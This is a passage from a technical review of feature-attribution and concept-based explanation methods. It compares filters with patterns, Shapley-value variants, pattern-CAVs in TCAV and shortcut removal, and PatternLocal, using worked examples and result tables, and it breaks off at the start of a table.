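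Deletion tests support this side too. Fixing x2 at its mean of 0 changes the output to y + ε and raises the error variance from 0 to 1. Fixing x1 at its mean instead changes the output to −ε and raises the error variance to 2. Read as a description of the model, (1, 0) implies that deleting x2 would cause no loss, so the pattern-based attribution is unfaithful by this test.

A test that checks only the order of the features would accept (1, 0), since x1 comes first in both rankings. Adding a second copy of the informative feature makes the order wrong too. Let x1 and x2 both equal y + ε and let x3 = ε. The shortest filter that recovers y is (½, ½, −1). Deleting either informative feature raises the error variance by 0.5, while deleting the suppressor raises it by 1. The suppressor therefore ranks first in this test, although its entry in the pattern (1, 1, 0) is zero.

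But the deletion test can't independently validate marginal Shapley values, because both measure the same thing. When a linear model makes no error, fixing a feature at its mean increases the mean squared error by the squared weight times the feature's variance, which is also the variance of the feature's marginal Shapley value.

The same applies to an experiment by Chen and colleagues with a logistic regression that predicted loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their means, and recorded how fast the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much faster with marginal values than with conditional ones. This result was almost guaranteed, because replacing a feature with its mean in a linear model changes the output by exactly the feature's marginal Shapley value. The experiment does show that the two versions differ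 enough to matter to an applicant who wants to change the bank's decision.

### The argument from the data

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues start from what people want to do with an explanation. They define the *statistical association property*. A method has this property if every feature it gives a non-zero score is associated with the target. Weights, both versions of SHAP and most other popular methods lack it. Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient for the common purposes of explanations. It is a weak requirement, since a method that scored every feature zero would meet it.

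One purpose of an explanation is to check a model. A radiologist might reject an accurate model because a heat map highlights tissue unrelated to cancer, even though the model uses that tissue only to remove unwanted variation. In another example, a hiring model has a non-zero weight on a protected attribute, perhaps because this removes the attribute's influence from another feature.

The two-feature example shows how an audit could introduce the bias it was meant to remove. Suppose y is an applicant's ability, ε is age (both in standardised units), and a test favours older applicants, so that the test score is x1 = y + ε. The model x1 − x2 subtracts age, so its output is independent of age. If an auditor sees the weight of −1 on age and removes age from the model, only the test score remains, and its correlation with age is 0.71. Clark and colleagues likewise argue that if a model uses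 a watermark purely as a suppressor, "correcting" the model is unnecessary and may make it less accurate.

The other side can reply that age affects individual decisions. Two applicants with the same test score of 3 and ages of 2 and 0 get outputs of 1 and 3. The older one may well want to know that age made the difference, even though the model is unbiased on average. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) uses age to show how the purposes of explanations conflict. Age belongs in an explanation that helps someone contest a decision, but not in advice on how to get a better one, because nobody can become younger.

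Another purpose of an explanation is to find targets for intervention. Haufe and colleagues write that intervening on a suppressor can leave the output of an optimal model unchanged, whereas Janzing and colleagues count any input with a weight as a cause of the output. Both are right, because they consider different interventions. In the breakfast example, Martin and Haufe put the probability of diabetes at about 94% for a glucose reading of 140 after 60 units of carbohydrate. If the patient had eaten 50 units more, the reading would have been 160 and the probability would still have been 94%. If a nurse had instead typed 110 units into the form and left the reading at 140, the probability would have dropped below 1%. Neither change would affect the patient's health. Haufe and colleagues analyse the change to the meal, which matters to the patient, while Janzing and colleagues analyse the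 typing error, which matters to anyone who maintains the system.

Haufe and colleagues also reject deletion tests, which give higher scores to methods that highlight suppressors. Avoiding the unrealistic inputs that deletion creates reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The error variance still rises from 0 to 0.5 if one replaces x2 with its expected value given x1, or retrains the model without x2.

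Wilming and colleagues' case is weakest on how people read importance scores. They argue that people who hear that a feature is important usually assume it is associated with the target. This claim is plausible, but they support it with examples, such as a pathologist who looks for familiar patterns in a heat map. An engineer who knows what a gradient is would not assume this. Freiesleben and König argue that explanation methods are not wrong, since each describes a different aspect of a model, but they concede that the explanations are very hard to interpret.

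### Same data, different causes

Giving zero importance to every feature that has no association with the target can hide real effects. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, describe an exam in which doing the homework adds 4 points and attending a review session adds 2. Half the students do the homework and half attend the session, but only a quarter of students make the same choice on both, so most of those at the session skipped the homework. The average score is 3 points with or without the session, so attendance has zero covariance with the result and the covariance rule gives it no importance. Attendance fits this report's definition of a suppressor, even though it adds 2 points.

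In the two-feature example, x1 could also be a household's income and x2 its spending, both measured from their averages, with the same variances and covariance as before. Savings are y = x1 − x2. If the values are normally distributed, the data have the same distribution as in the original example. The filter is still (1, −1) and the pattern (1, 0), so the pattern shows spending as irrelevant to savings, even though each unit less of spending adds a unit to savings. Because the data and the model are the same in both cases, no method that uses only these can treat x2 as irrelevant in one and as a cause in the other.

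In the exam and household examples, a direct effect and a correlation cancel exactly by coincidence, whereas in the breakfast example the zero follows from the causal structure. Partial cancellation does not require a coincidence, and König and colleagues found a case in data on 6,496 wines. Residual sugar and density are positively correlated but have opposite effects on rated quality, so much of their predictive value appears only when a model includes both.

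Martin and Haufe conclude that attribution requires causal knowledge. The glucose reading is a *collider*, a variable with two causes, here diabetes and breakfast. Once the reading is known, either cause gives information about the other, even though the two are independent. Their method, cc-Shapley, breaks this link by treating the other features as set by intervention. In the two-feature example, if x2 influences x1 as breakfast influences glucose, the suppressor gets 0 and the informative feature gets 1.25, so the scores no longer add up to the output. If x2 only measures a disturbance that also reaches x1, the score of x1 becomes 1.5. For the household, if income influences spending, spending gets −0.25. The user must specify which causal structure holds, because the data cannot distinguish these cases.

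Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it usually changed the first feature's importance considerably, but setting it by intervention did not. The method generally requires the user to know the causal graph. In these tests, an algorithm was able to infer the graph from the data because the relations were linear and the noise was not normally distributed. The number of models to fit also grows quickly with the number of features, and the method doesn't apply directly to images, where a pixel has no fixed meaning.

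Earlier proposals used causal knowledge differently. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) still explains the model's output, but lets an intervention on one feature affect the features it influences. If the features are related only through a common cause, this gives the marginal Shapley values. Asymmetric Shapley values consider only feature orders in which causes come before their effects. The table shows the scores for the sample (3, 2), assuming for the causal methods that x2 influences x1.

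| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | 3 | −2 |
| Causal Shapley values | 2 | −1 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| cc-Shapley | 1.25 | 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 1 | 0 |
| PatternAttribution | 1 | 0 |

The last two agree for every sample in this example, although one uses a causal order and the other only a covariance.

### Two definitions of signal

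So far the distractor has been independent of the target. When the two are correlated, people who agree that an explanation should be faithful to the data can still disagree about which explanation is correct, because "signal" has two definitions.

A feature contains signal under the statistical definition if it is associated with the target, whereas signal under the generative definition is whatever the target contributes in the equation that produced the data. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* uses such an equation, which has the same form as the forward model from brain imaging.

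In the two-feature example with a correlation of −0.5 between y and ε, the covariance rule returns (0.5, −0.5). This is correct under the statistical definition, because when y rises by one unit, x1 rises by half a unit on average and x2 falls by half a unit, and x2 alone explains a quarter of the variance of y. Under the generative definition, the rule should instead return (1, 0), the pattern that multiplies y in the equation x = (1, 0)·y + (1, 1)·ε.

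That equation is not the only one that fits, though. One can split the distractor into a part that follows y and a remainder ε′ that does not covary with it, so that ε = −0.5·y + ε′. Substituting this gives

x1 = 0.5·y + ε′
x2 = −0.5·y + ε′.

These equations describe the same data, and their pattern is (0.5, −0.5). Which of the two forms is right depends on what would happen if y changed by itself. Suppose y is a person's attention and ε is the voltage from blinking, and people blink less while they pay attention. If attention suppresses blinking, raising attention changes both features and the second form is right. If people blink less only because the experimenter scheduled the demanding tasks between pauses for blinking, raising attention leaves ε unchanged and the first form is right. The generative definition is therefore causal, and a covariance can't determine which form is right.

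The choice of definition matters when conditions change. If a new experiment removes the correlation, the covariance pattern changes from (0.5, −0.5) to (1, 0), and x2 stops being informative. The pattern in the first equation and the filter (1, −1) stay the same, and the filter extracts y without error in both experiments. A researcher can use the statistical definition to find where the information is in one dataset, but needs the generative definition if the map is expected to hold under other conditions, and must then know or assume how the distractor arises.

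Correlation also makes the scores for single samples harder to interpret. For y = 1 and ε = 2, the conditional Shapley values become (1.75, −0.75), while the marginal ones remain (3, −2). PatternAttribution with the covariance pattern gives (0.5, 0.5). A high x2 now suggests a low y, and the model subtracts x2, yet PatternAttribution gives it a positive score because it multiplies a negative weight by a negative pattern entry. The score depends on the value of x2 only through the output, so it would be a mistake to read it as evidence for or against a high output.

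### Matching explanations to questions

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the Shapley versions depends on the application. They prefer the marginal version for loans and the conditional version for biological discovery. Their second experiment used gene activity in patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, and adding noise. They trained a model with an L1 penalty, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal ones.

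This supports spreading credit over correlated features, but it doesn't test suppressors. In the simulation, the 40 genes cause the response, and no other gene could improve a model that already had them all. Adding an L2 penalty to the model also made the marginal ranking recover more of the 40 genes. The penalized model trained in seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. The conditional version, which Chen and colleagues call true to the data, still gives −0.25 to a feature independent of the target.

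Researchers have not settled on a default since then. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, objects that the marginal version evaluates models on implausible combinations of features. Freiesleben and König share this objection because models that make similar predictions on real data can make very different ones elsewhere. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as the standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most common software uses the marginal one.

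*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) holds that the conditional version is the relevant one for finding features that carry information about the prediction, and develops confidence intervals for it. This claim is true only if "information" includes what a feature adds when combined with others. In the two-feature example, the output is independent of x2, but conditional Shapley values split the explained variance into 0.75 for x1 and 0.25 for x2. With enough data, a valid confidence interval around 0.25 would exclude zero, and a reader could take this as proof that x2 carries information about the target on its own.

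König and colleagues split a feature's importance into three parts instead of giving it a single score. They start from the loss in explained variance when a model is refitted without the feature, which is 0.5 for the suppressor x2. They then separate what the feature explains alone, what it adds through interactions, and what it adds or loses through dependence on the other features. For x2 these parts are 0, 0 and 0.5, so its contribution comes entirely from its dependence on the other features, not from information it contains by itself.

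Haufe and colleagues similarly recognize that explanations serve different purposes. A regulator may ask whether a protected attribute unduly affects decisions, a physician may ask whether a model relies on confounded features, and a developer may ask which features the model uses in order to remove the rest. They write that "no single explanation can be the answer to all three questions", and they accept that most existing attribution methods are meant to answer the developer's question. There is therefore less disagreement than the papers' titles suggest. The table gives the answers for x2 in the two-feature example with an independent distractor.

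| Question | What can answer it | Answer for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the feature linearly associated with the target? | Covariance rule | No |
| What happens to the output if this input changes and the others stay fixed? | Weights, marginal Shapley values | It falls by 1 for each unit |
| Does the feature improve prediction once the others are known? | Refitting without it | Yes, the error variance would otherwise be 0.5 |
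| How does one's expectation of the output change on learning this feature of a sample? | Conditional Shapley values | By −0.25 for the sample (3, 2), averaged over both orders |
| What happens to the target if someone changes the feature in the world? | A causal model | Nothing for breakfast, a fall of 1 per unit for spending |

Conditional Shapley values are the hardest of these to justify for a linear model. They can give credit to a feature that the model ignores, so they are not faithful to the model, and to a feature that is independent of the target, so they are not faithful to the data either. They measure how much the expected prediction changes, on average, when a person learns each feature's value one by one in random order, which few users want to know.

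For many purposes, reporting both the filter and the pattern is more useful than any compromise between them. If a feature has a large weight but a pattern entry near zero, the model uses it only in combination with other features. If it has a zero weight but a large pattern entry, the feature is informative but the model ignores it. An auditor who saw both numbers for age in the hiring model would at least know to check whether the output depends on age before deleting anything. Researchers have since proposed reporting two directions for concepts in deep networks as well.

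## Pattern-based concept activation vectors, 2022 to 2025

Seeing both the filter and the pattern helps when each feature, such as age, is meaningful by itself. Individual pixels have no such meaning, and people examining an image classifier usually want to know about concepts such as stripes or band-aids. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, therefore studied the network's internal layers instead of its inputs. They looked for a direction in one layer that represents a human concept, and called it a *concept activation vector* (CAV).

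### From pixels to concepts

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, its *activations*. We can split the network at any layer into a lower part, which computes the activations x from the image, and an upper part, the *head*, which computes the class scores from x. The activations take the place of the features, and the target is a label t that indicates whether an image contains the concept.

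To find a CAV for "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped objects and random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The classifier's weight vector is the CAV. The network does not need retraining, and the concept does not have to be one of its classes. Kim and colleagues obtained results with as few as 30 images from a search engine.

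They describe a CAV as a vector in the direction of the activations of the concept's examples, which would be a pattern, but they compute it as a classifier's weight vector, which is a filter. Most later users kept the classifier, usually a linear support vector machine (SVM), which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest samples of both groups. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) call these weight vectors filter-CAVs and argue that many applications need pattern-CAVs instead.

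### The difference of the class means

A pattern-CAV is the covariance rule applied to the activations and the concept label, a = cov[x, t]/var[t]. When t is 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the others, the rule becomes very simple. Let p be the share of images with the concept, and let μ₊ and μ₋ be the mean activations with and without it. The overall mean is then p·μ₊ + (1 − p)·μ₋, and

cov[x, t] = p·μ₊ − p·(p·μ₊ + (1 − p)·μ₋) = p·(1 − p)·(μ₊ − μ₋).

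The variance of t is also p·(1 − p), so

a = μ₊ − μ₋.

The pattern-CAV is the mean activation for examples with the concept minus the mean activation for examples without it. Using labels of −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 halves its length but doesn't change its direction. The method doesn't require training a classifier or choosing a penalty, and because it uses only one layer, it avoids the errors that come from stacking patterns across layers in PatternNet.

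The difference of means was used as a CAV before Pahde and colleagues' work. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) traces it to work by Martin in 2019. *ConEx* (2026), which builds heat maps from concepts, uses it on the grounds that it withstands perturbations better than an SVM. *FastCAV* (2025) subtracts the mean of all images from the mean of the concept images, which gives the same direction because μ₊ minus the overall mean equals (1 − p)·(μ₊ − μ₋). Pahde and colleagues added the link to filters and patterns, which explains why the two kinds of CAV differ, and experiments that measure how much they differ.

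### Scaling a feature and turning the distractor

Their first two experiments use two activations. Half the samples contain the concept, which adds 1 to the first activation, so the true direction is (1, 0). Both activations also contain independent normal noise with the same variance σ². The best filter and the pattern agree here, as they did for the two features that contained only independent noise.

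In the scaling experiment, Pahde and colleagues multiply the first activation by 1,000. The concept then moves that activation 1,000 times as far, so the first entry of the pattern, the difference of means, grows by the same factor. The best solution for an unpenalised logistic regression is now to divide the first weight of its filter by 1,000, which leaves its predictions unchanged. This changes the filter's direction unless the second weight is exactly zero, which it never is in a finite sample. For example, if the filter was (1, 0.05) before the scaling, it becomes (0.001, 0.05), which is 89 degrees from the concept direction.

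In the rotation experiment, the scale stays the same and a distractor with variance 1 joins the noise, along the direction (sin τ, cos τ). Consider filters of the form (1, w2). The distance between the two groups in the output is 1 for all of them, because the concept affects only the first activation. The spread within each group does depend on w2. Its variance is

σ² + w2²·σ² + (sin τ + w2·cos τ)²,

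which is smallest at

w2 = −sin τ·cos τ/(σ² + cos² τ).

Groups that spread less are easier to separate, so the classifier's filter turns away from the distractor. For σ² = 0.1, the filter is off by 27 degrees at τ = 30°, 40 degrees at 45° and 51 degrees at 60°. It is correct at τ = 0° and at 90°, where no choice of w2 can cancel the distractor. The difference of means is (1, 0) for every τ because the distractor has the same average in both groups.

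Pahde and colleagues prove that logistic regression and SVMs select the filter with the smaller spread. Their proof for SVMs is a little strained because it needs a large sample but also assumes that a straight boundary separates the groups perfectly, and large samples from normal distributions eventually overlap. The argument about variance does not depend on that assumption. When they repeated the experiment with 1,024 activations, a rotated distractor and 100 further distractors in randomly chosen dimensions, the pattern-CAV stayed close to the true direction, but the SVM's filter did not.

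### A sensitivity that the model lacks

A wrong direction matters most when someone uses it to test what a network relies on. Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs for this purpose, in a procedure called *testing with concept activation vectors* (TCAV). For each image, TCAV computes the *concept sensitivity*, which is how fast a class score changes when the activations move along the CAV. It equals g·h, where g is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations and h is the CAV. The TCAV score of a class is the share of its images with a positive sensitivity. If moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score for nine out of ten zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

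Any set of images yields a CAV, so a CAV can be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, each time with different random photographs, and keep the result only if the TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5.

If h is the pattern a, the sensitivity g·a is the rate at which the class score changes as the amount of the concept rises, because a small rise moves the activations along a. With a filter w, g·w gives the effect of moving the activations along w, which is not the direction the concept moves them.

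Pahde and colleagues show the consequence with a linear head that has the weights (1, −1). Some samples of one class contain a concept along (1, 1). Adding the concept raises both activations equally, and the output does not change, so the true sensitivity is zero. They then add a distractor and turn it. At 45 degrees from the concept it can lie along (1, 0), for example. With a variance of 1 for the distractor and 0.1 for the independent noise, the least-squares filter is proportional to (0.1, 1.1), and

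g·h = 1·0.1 − 1·1.1 = −1.

With the filter-CAV, the concept therefore appears to lower the class score. If the distractor lies along (0, 1) instead, the filter is (1.1, 0.1) and the sensitivity is +1, even though the head is the same in both cases and ignores the concept. In the experiment by Pahde and colleagues, the sensitivity likewise varied with the angle of the distractor when they used an SVM's filter, but stayed at zero when they used the pattern-CAV.

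The TCAV score exaggerates the error because it counts only the signs of the sensitivities. A linear head has the same gradient for every sample, so its score can only be 0 or 1. The significance test does not catch the error if every new set of photographs contains the distractor, because the filter-CAV is then wrong in the same way each time and the test finds the wrong result significant. In this example, a pattern-CAV has only random errors, which make the sensitivity slightly positive in about half of the runs and slightly negative in the rest. The average score is therefore close to 0.5, and the test works as intended.

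### How close the directions come in real networks

To measure the error in trained networks, Pahde and colleagues needed concepts that they could add to an image or remove from it. They used three datasets:

- ISIC2019 contains 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight classes. They printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images.
- Pediatric Bone Age contains 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, which the network sorts into five age groups. They brightened 20% of the images in one group.
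- FunnyBirds is a generator of artificial birds. They defined ten classes, each by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and chose all other parts at random.

For each test image, they computed the activations with and without the concept and took the difference as the true direction. In FunnyBirds, they removed a concept by replacing the part that defines the class with a random one. They then averaged the cosine similarity between the CAV and these true directions.

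Pattern-CAVs aligned significantly better with the true directions than SVM filters did in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on all three datasets. The filters were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Rescaling the activations before training brought the filters closer to the true directions on the two medical datasets, so part of their error came from the scaling problem, but they still aligned less well than pattern-CAVs. Pattern-CAVs were also less affected by having fewer examples and by wrong concept labels.

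The definition of the true direction favours the pattern-CAV. Averaged over many images, the true direction is the mean activation with the concept minus the mean activation of the same images without it. A pattern-CAV estimates the same difference of means, except that its two groups may contain different images. It is therefore unsurprising that the pattern-CAV came closer to the true direction than the filters did, and the informative result is how far the filters are from that direction. The definition is still sensible for anyone who wants to know what adding a concept does to a network. Inserting a timestamp changes only the timestamp, so the difference in activations shows its effect under the generative definition of signal, without contributions from correlated concepts.

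FunnyBirds also allows a test of TCAV, because the networks have to use the part that defines a class. The TCAV score for that part should therefore be far from 0.5. With pattern-CAVs, the score differed from 0.5 by the maximum possible amount, also 0.5, for VGG-16, EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-18. With filter-CAVs, the difference reached this maximum only for ResNet-18. In ResNet-18, the sensitivity spreads over the whole image, and Pahde and colleagues suggest that this makes noise in irrelevant regions less harmful.

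This test is easier than it looks because it uses the absolute distance from 0.5, so a CAV that pointed the wrong way for every image would also get a perfect score. Every concept in the test matters to the network, so only the two-dimensional example tests whether a method detects sensitivity where there is none.

### Removing a learned shortcut

Networks trained on the altered medical images learn to rely on the timestamp or the brightness. If the direction of such an artefact is known, further training may reduce the network's reliance on it. Pahde and colleagues used RR-ClArC, which continues training with an added penalty of (g·h)², where g is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations and h is the CAV. The penalty is zero when the class score no longer changes along the CAV.

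The two-feature example shows why the direction matters. With the pattern (1, 0), the penalty forces the first entry of g to zero, so the head's output doesn't depend on the signal. With the filter (1, −1), the penalty only forces the two entries of g to be equal. A head with g = (0.5, 0.5) therefore incurs no penalty, although its output still rises by 0.5 for every unit of the signal.

Pahde and colleagues corrected each network with one pattern-CAV and with four kinds of filter-CAV (lasso, logistic and ridge regression, and an SVM). They measured accuracy on clean images and on images that all contained the artefact. They also measured the share of relevance on the artefact, using LRP for convolutional networks and SHAP for the vision transformer. The final paper omits ResNet-18, whose results come from an earlier version, *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022).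 For the timestamp, each cell of the table gives the value without correction, then the range for the four filter-CAVs, then the value for the pattern-CAV.

| Network | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, timestamp on every image | Relevance on the timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.82 / 0.81–0.82 / 0.80 | 0.28 / 0.30–0.37 / 0.69 | 0.62 / 0.54–0.60 / 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.85 / 0.84–0.85 / 0.84 | 0.51 / 0.58–0.69 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.39–0.45 / 0.37 |
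| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.87 / 0.82–0.86 / 0.85 | 0.55 / 0.64–0.67 / 0.72 | 0.55 / 0.51–0.52 / 0.48 |
| Vision transformer | 0.88 / 0.87–0.88 / 0.88 | 0.67 / 0.61–0.72 / 0.73 | 0.15 / 0.16–0.22 / 0.16 |
| ResNet-18 (earlier version) | 0.84 / 0.82–0.84 / 0.76 | 0.54 / 0.54–0.60 / 0.73 | 0.30 / 0.29 / 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 (earlier version) | 0.87 / 0.86–0.87 / 0.86 | 0.55 / 0.54–0.55 / 0.61 | 0.55 / 0.55 / 0.52 |

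The pattern-CAV works best by far on VGG-16, where it raises accuracy on stamped images from 0.28 to 0.69. No filter-CAV raises it above 0.37. The pattern-CAV also does better on band-aids, which occur in the original ISIC2019 photographs. It reduces the LRP relevance on the band-aid from 0.51 to 0.31, while the filter-CAVs reduce it only to between 0.43 and 0.50. The watermark study by Clark and colleagues gives reason to doubt LRP as a measure. Accuracy on stamped images is better evidence because it doesn't depend on an explanation method, and the two measures agree for VGG-16.

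On the other networks, the gain is smaller or comes with lower accuracy on clean images. For ResNet-18, the pattern-CAV raises accuracy on stamped images to 0.73 but lowers it on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76, and the relevance on the timestamp barely changes. On brightened X-rays, the same network reaches 0.67 with the pattern-CAV, compared with 0.74 with logistic regression. Pahde and colleagues suspect that other useful signals correlate with the direction of the artefact. For the vision transformer, the pattern-CAV and the best filter-CAV perform about equally well.

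The two sets of results for EfficientNet-B0 show that accuracy also depends heavily on other parts of the procedure. In the earlier version, the pattern-CAV raised accuracy on brightened X-rays from 0.46 to 0.61, while no filter-CAV exceeded 0.50. But it lowered accuracy on clean X-rays from 0.79 to 0.74, and in the band-aid experiment it lowered accuracy by 0.03 on images both with and without a band-aid. In the final version, the uncorrected network has the same scores on the X-rays, but the pattern-CAV and two filter-CAVs, the SVM and logistic regression, all reach 0.75 on brightened images and 0.77 on clean ones. The losses in the band-aid experiment have disappeared. The earlier version corrected this network after its last convolutional layer, whereas the final one allowed any of the last three, which may explain the change. The filter-CAVs' results on the X-rays improved more between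 versions than they had from switching to a pattern-CAV in the earlier version.

### Detecting a concept

Pahde and colleagues consider filters better than pattern-CAVs for deciding whether an image contains a concept. In the two-feature example, using the pattern (1, 0) as a filter would leave the distractor in the output. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) points out that one can still use a pattern-CAV as a classifier by adding a threshold, though no threshold removes the distractor. *Probing the Probes* (2025) places the threshold halfway between the projections of the two class means.

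Their example of such a task is the concept bottleneck model, which scores an image on each of several concepts and then predicts the class from these scores. The final step is a linear classifier, which can compensate for CAVs that point in somewhat wrong directions but cannot restore information lost in the scoring.

### Other concepts in the class means

The second limit that Pahde and colleagues name is more serious. They leave the separation of correlated concepts to future research, and the class-mean form shows exactly what goes wrong without it. Suppose the activations contain several concepts,

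x = a₁·c₁ + a₂·c₂ + … + n,

where c₁ is the label t, the other c's are the amounts of the other concepts, and the noise n has the same mean in both groups. Taking the mean of each group and subtracting gives

μ₊ − μ₋ = a₁ + a₂·(m₂₊ − m₂₋) + …,

where m₂₊ and m₂₋ are the average amounts of the second concept in images with and without the first. The pattern-CAV therefore contains every concept whose average differs between the two groups, in proportion to the difference. This is the covariance rule's error for a correlated distractor in another form, because for a label of 0 or 1 the slope cov[c₂, t]/var[t] equals the difference m₂₊ − m₂₋.

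A concept that varies strongly but has the same average in both groups does not affect the pattern-CAV, which is why the rotation experiment left it unchanged. But if a strong concept's average differs even slightly between the groups, it can shift the pattern-CAV considerably. If the second concept moves the activations ten times as far as the first, in a perpendicular direction, and occurs in 60% of the images with the first concept and 50% of those without, it contributes 0.1·10 = 1, as much as the first concept. The CAV is then 45 degrees off, and collecting more images of the same kind does not correct the error.

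TCAV can then give a wrong result with a pattern-CAV as well. If the head ignores the first concept but uses the second, the sensitivity is g·a₂ times the difference in averages. In a linear head, even a tiny difference can make the TCAV score 0 or 1. The error is again the same in every run, so retraining the CAV does not reveal it. *α-TCAV* (2026) treats CAVs as random vectors to describe how they vary from one sample to the next, but this error does not come from that variation.

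Real-world examples of a concept usually differ from the comparison examples in more than one way. When Kim and colleagues used a filter-CAV for "CEO" to sort photographs of stripes by similarity, the top three were pinstripes. They present this as a way to discover biases in the example images, but a difference of means would also pick up suits and ties if they were more common in the pictures of CEOs.

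The timestamp is an even clearer case, because it appears only on melanomas. If a fifth of the unstamped images show melanomas, the difference of means between stamped and unstamped images contains the full timestamp direction plus 0.8 of the melanoma direction. Penalising that vector also penalises the network for recognising melanomas. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) advises taking all the samples for a CAV from the same class, because a pattern-CAV otherwise points to a mixture of the artefact and the concepts that define the class. This removes the class difference but not other differences between stamped and unstamped images. For example, if the clinic that prints timestamps also uses a different camera, the CAV still includes the camera's effect on the images.

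*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) derives the difference of means by assuming that the unwanted concept varies independently of the wanted one in the data used for the estimate, which is the condition for a correct result. A balanced set of examples can meet this condition even if the two concepts always occur together in the network's training data. The experiments used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs whose backgrounds usually match the type of bird, and compared directions ranging from the filter to the pattern. Results improved steadily as the direction approached the pattern.

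Balancing requires knowing the other concept and finding images of every combination. If labels for both concepts exist but the combinations are unbalanced, one can regress the activations on both labels together. This separates the two directions, as the matrix form of the covariance rule did for a measured heartbeat. If such labels don't exist, other methods from 2025 and 2026 try to separate correlated concepts, and signal vectors, a later relative of pattern-CAVs, use only the samples that contain the concept.

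## Corrections for local surrogates, additive models and correlated concepts, 2025 and 2026

The covariance rule returns one pattern for a whole dataset, which suits a linear model because it uses the same weights for every sample. A non-linear model may rely on a feature for some samples and ignore it for others, and a single pattern averages over these cases. PatternNet had this problem on the XAI-TRIS images in which the shape moved from image to image. Several works from 2025 and 2026 keep the covariance but compute it on nearby samples, on transformed features or for many concepts together. Each replaces the original assumption, that the distractor does not covary with the target, with one of its own.

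### A pattern for each prediction

LIME and similar methods explain a prediction by the weights of a simple linear model, a *surrogate*, fitted around one sample. Those weights are a filter, so they highlight suppressors. PatternLocal, the method introduced in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, turns these weights into a pattern. It computes the surrogate's output ỹ = w·x for real training samples and then regresses the features of those samples on ỹ. A *kernel* gives samples close to the explained one more influence. With a squared penalty, the result is

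a = cov_K[x, ỹ] / (var_K[ỹ] + λ),

where K marks averages weighted by the kernel. The penalty λ divides every entry by the same number, so it shortens the pattern without turning it.

LIME's artificial inputs lack the correlations that make a suppressor useful for prediction, and PatternLocal restores them by using real samples. Regressing the features on the true labels would also restore them, but the resulting map would describe the task instead of the model.

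A small example has three features,

x1 = s1 + d
x2 = s2 − d
x3 = d,

where s1, s2 and d are independent, and the class depends on whether s1 and s2 have the same sign. The best model computes (x1 − x3)·(x2 + x3) = s1·s2. Around a sample with s1 = 1 and s2 = 3, its gradient is proportional to (3, 1, −2), so a method that reports local weights gives the suppressor x3 a large score. But for any other sample, the output of this surrogate is

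3·(s1 + d) + (s2 − d) − 2·d = 3·s1 + s2.

The distractor d cancels in every sample, even though the weights differ between samples. The feature x3 has zero covariance with the output, and the pattern is proportional to (3, 1, 0).

The published proof of this result has a gap, because it allows any kernel that depends only on distance but uses the covariances of the whole dataset. A narrow kernel changes those covariances, since samples inside a small ball vary about equally in all directions, however strongly the features correlate overall. This moves the pattern closer to the direction of the weights. In the two-feature example, a Gaussian kernel of width h gives a pattern in the direction (h² + 1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The error is 6 degrees for h = 3, 27 degrees for h = 1 and 39 degrees for h = 0.5, compared with 45 degrees for the filter. The kernel therefore has to be broad enough to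 preserve the correlations, but a broad kernel includes samples for which the surrogate may no longer describe the model. In a simulation of the three-feature example with 2,500 samples, x3 got a score close to zero, so a suitable width existed in that case.

PatternLocal thus assumes that the distractor does not covary with the surrogate's output among the samples the kernel selects. It also needs enough training samples in that neighbourhood, aligned so that a given pixel represents roughly the same thing in each. Such alignment is realistic for medical scans taken in a standard position but not for holiday photographs.

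The researchers compared PatternLocal with LIME, several gradient-based methods and two edge filters on XAI-TRIS. PatternLocal was clearly the best on XOR and on RIGID with independent noise. On RIGID with smoothed noise, it beat the other explanation methods, but the edge filters matched or beat it. When the researchers gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise in XOR, every method got worse except PatternLocal, as one would expect of a method that removes suppressors.

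But they had tuned each method on validation images by minimising the distance between its maps and the known answer. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and the plain gradient had none. Someone explaining a real model has no known answer to tune with, and in the example above the result depends heavily on the kernel's width.

The results on brain scans are mixed. The 7,500 images contained artificial lesions, and a network had to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. PatternLocal and LIME worked with *superpixels*, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The table gives the earth mover's distance from the true lesions and the share of importance outside them, first for the whole map and then only for regions that scored above 0.9 on a scale up to 1. Lower values are better.

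| Method | Distance, whole map | Distance, above 0.9 | Share outside, whole map | Share outside, above 0.9 |
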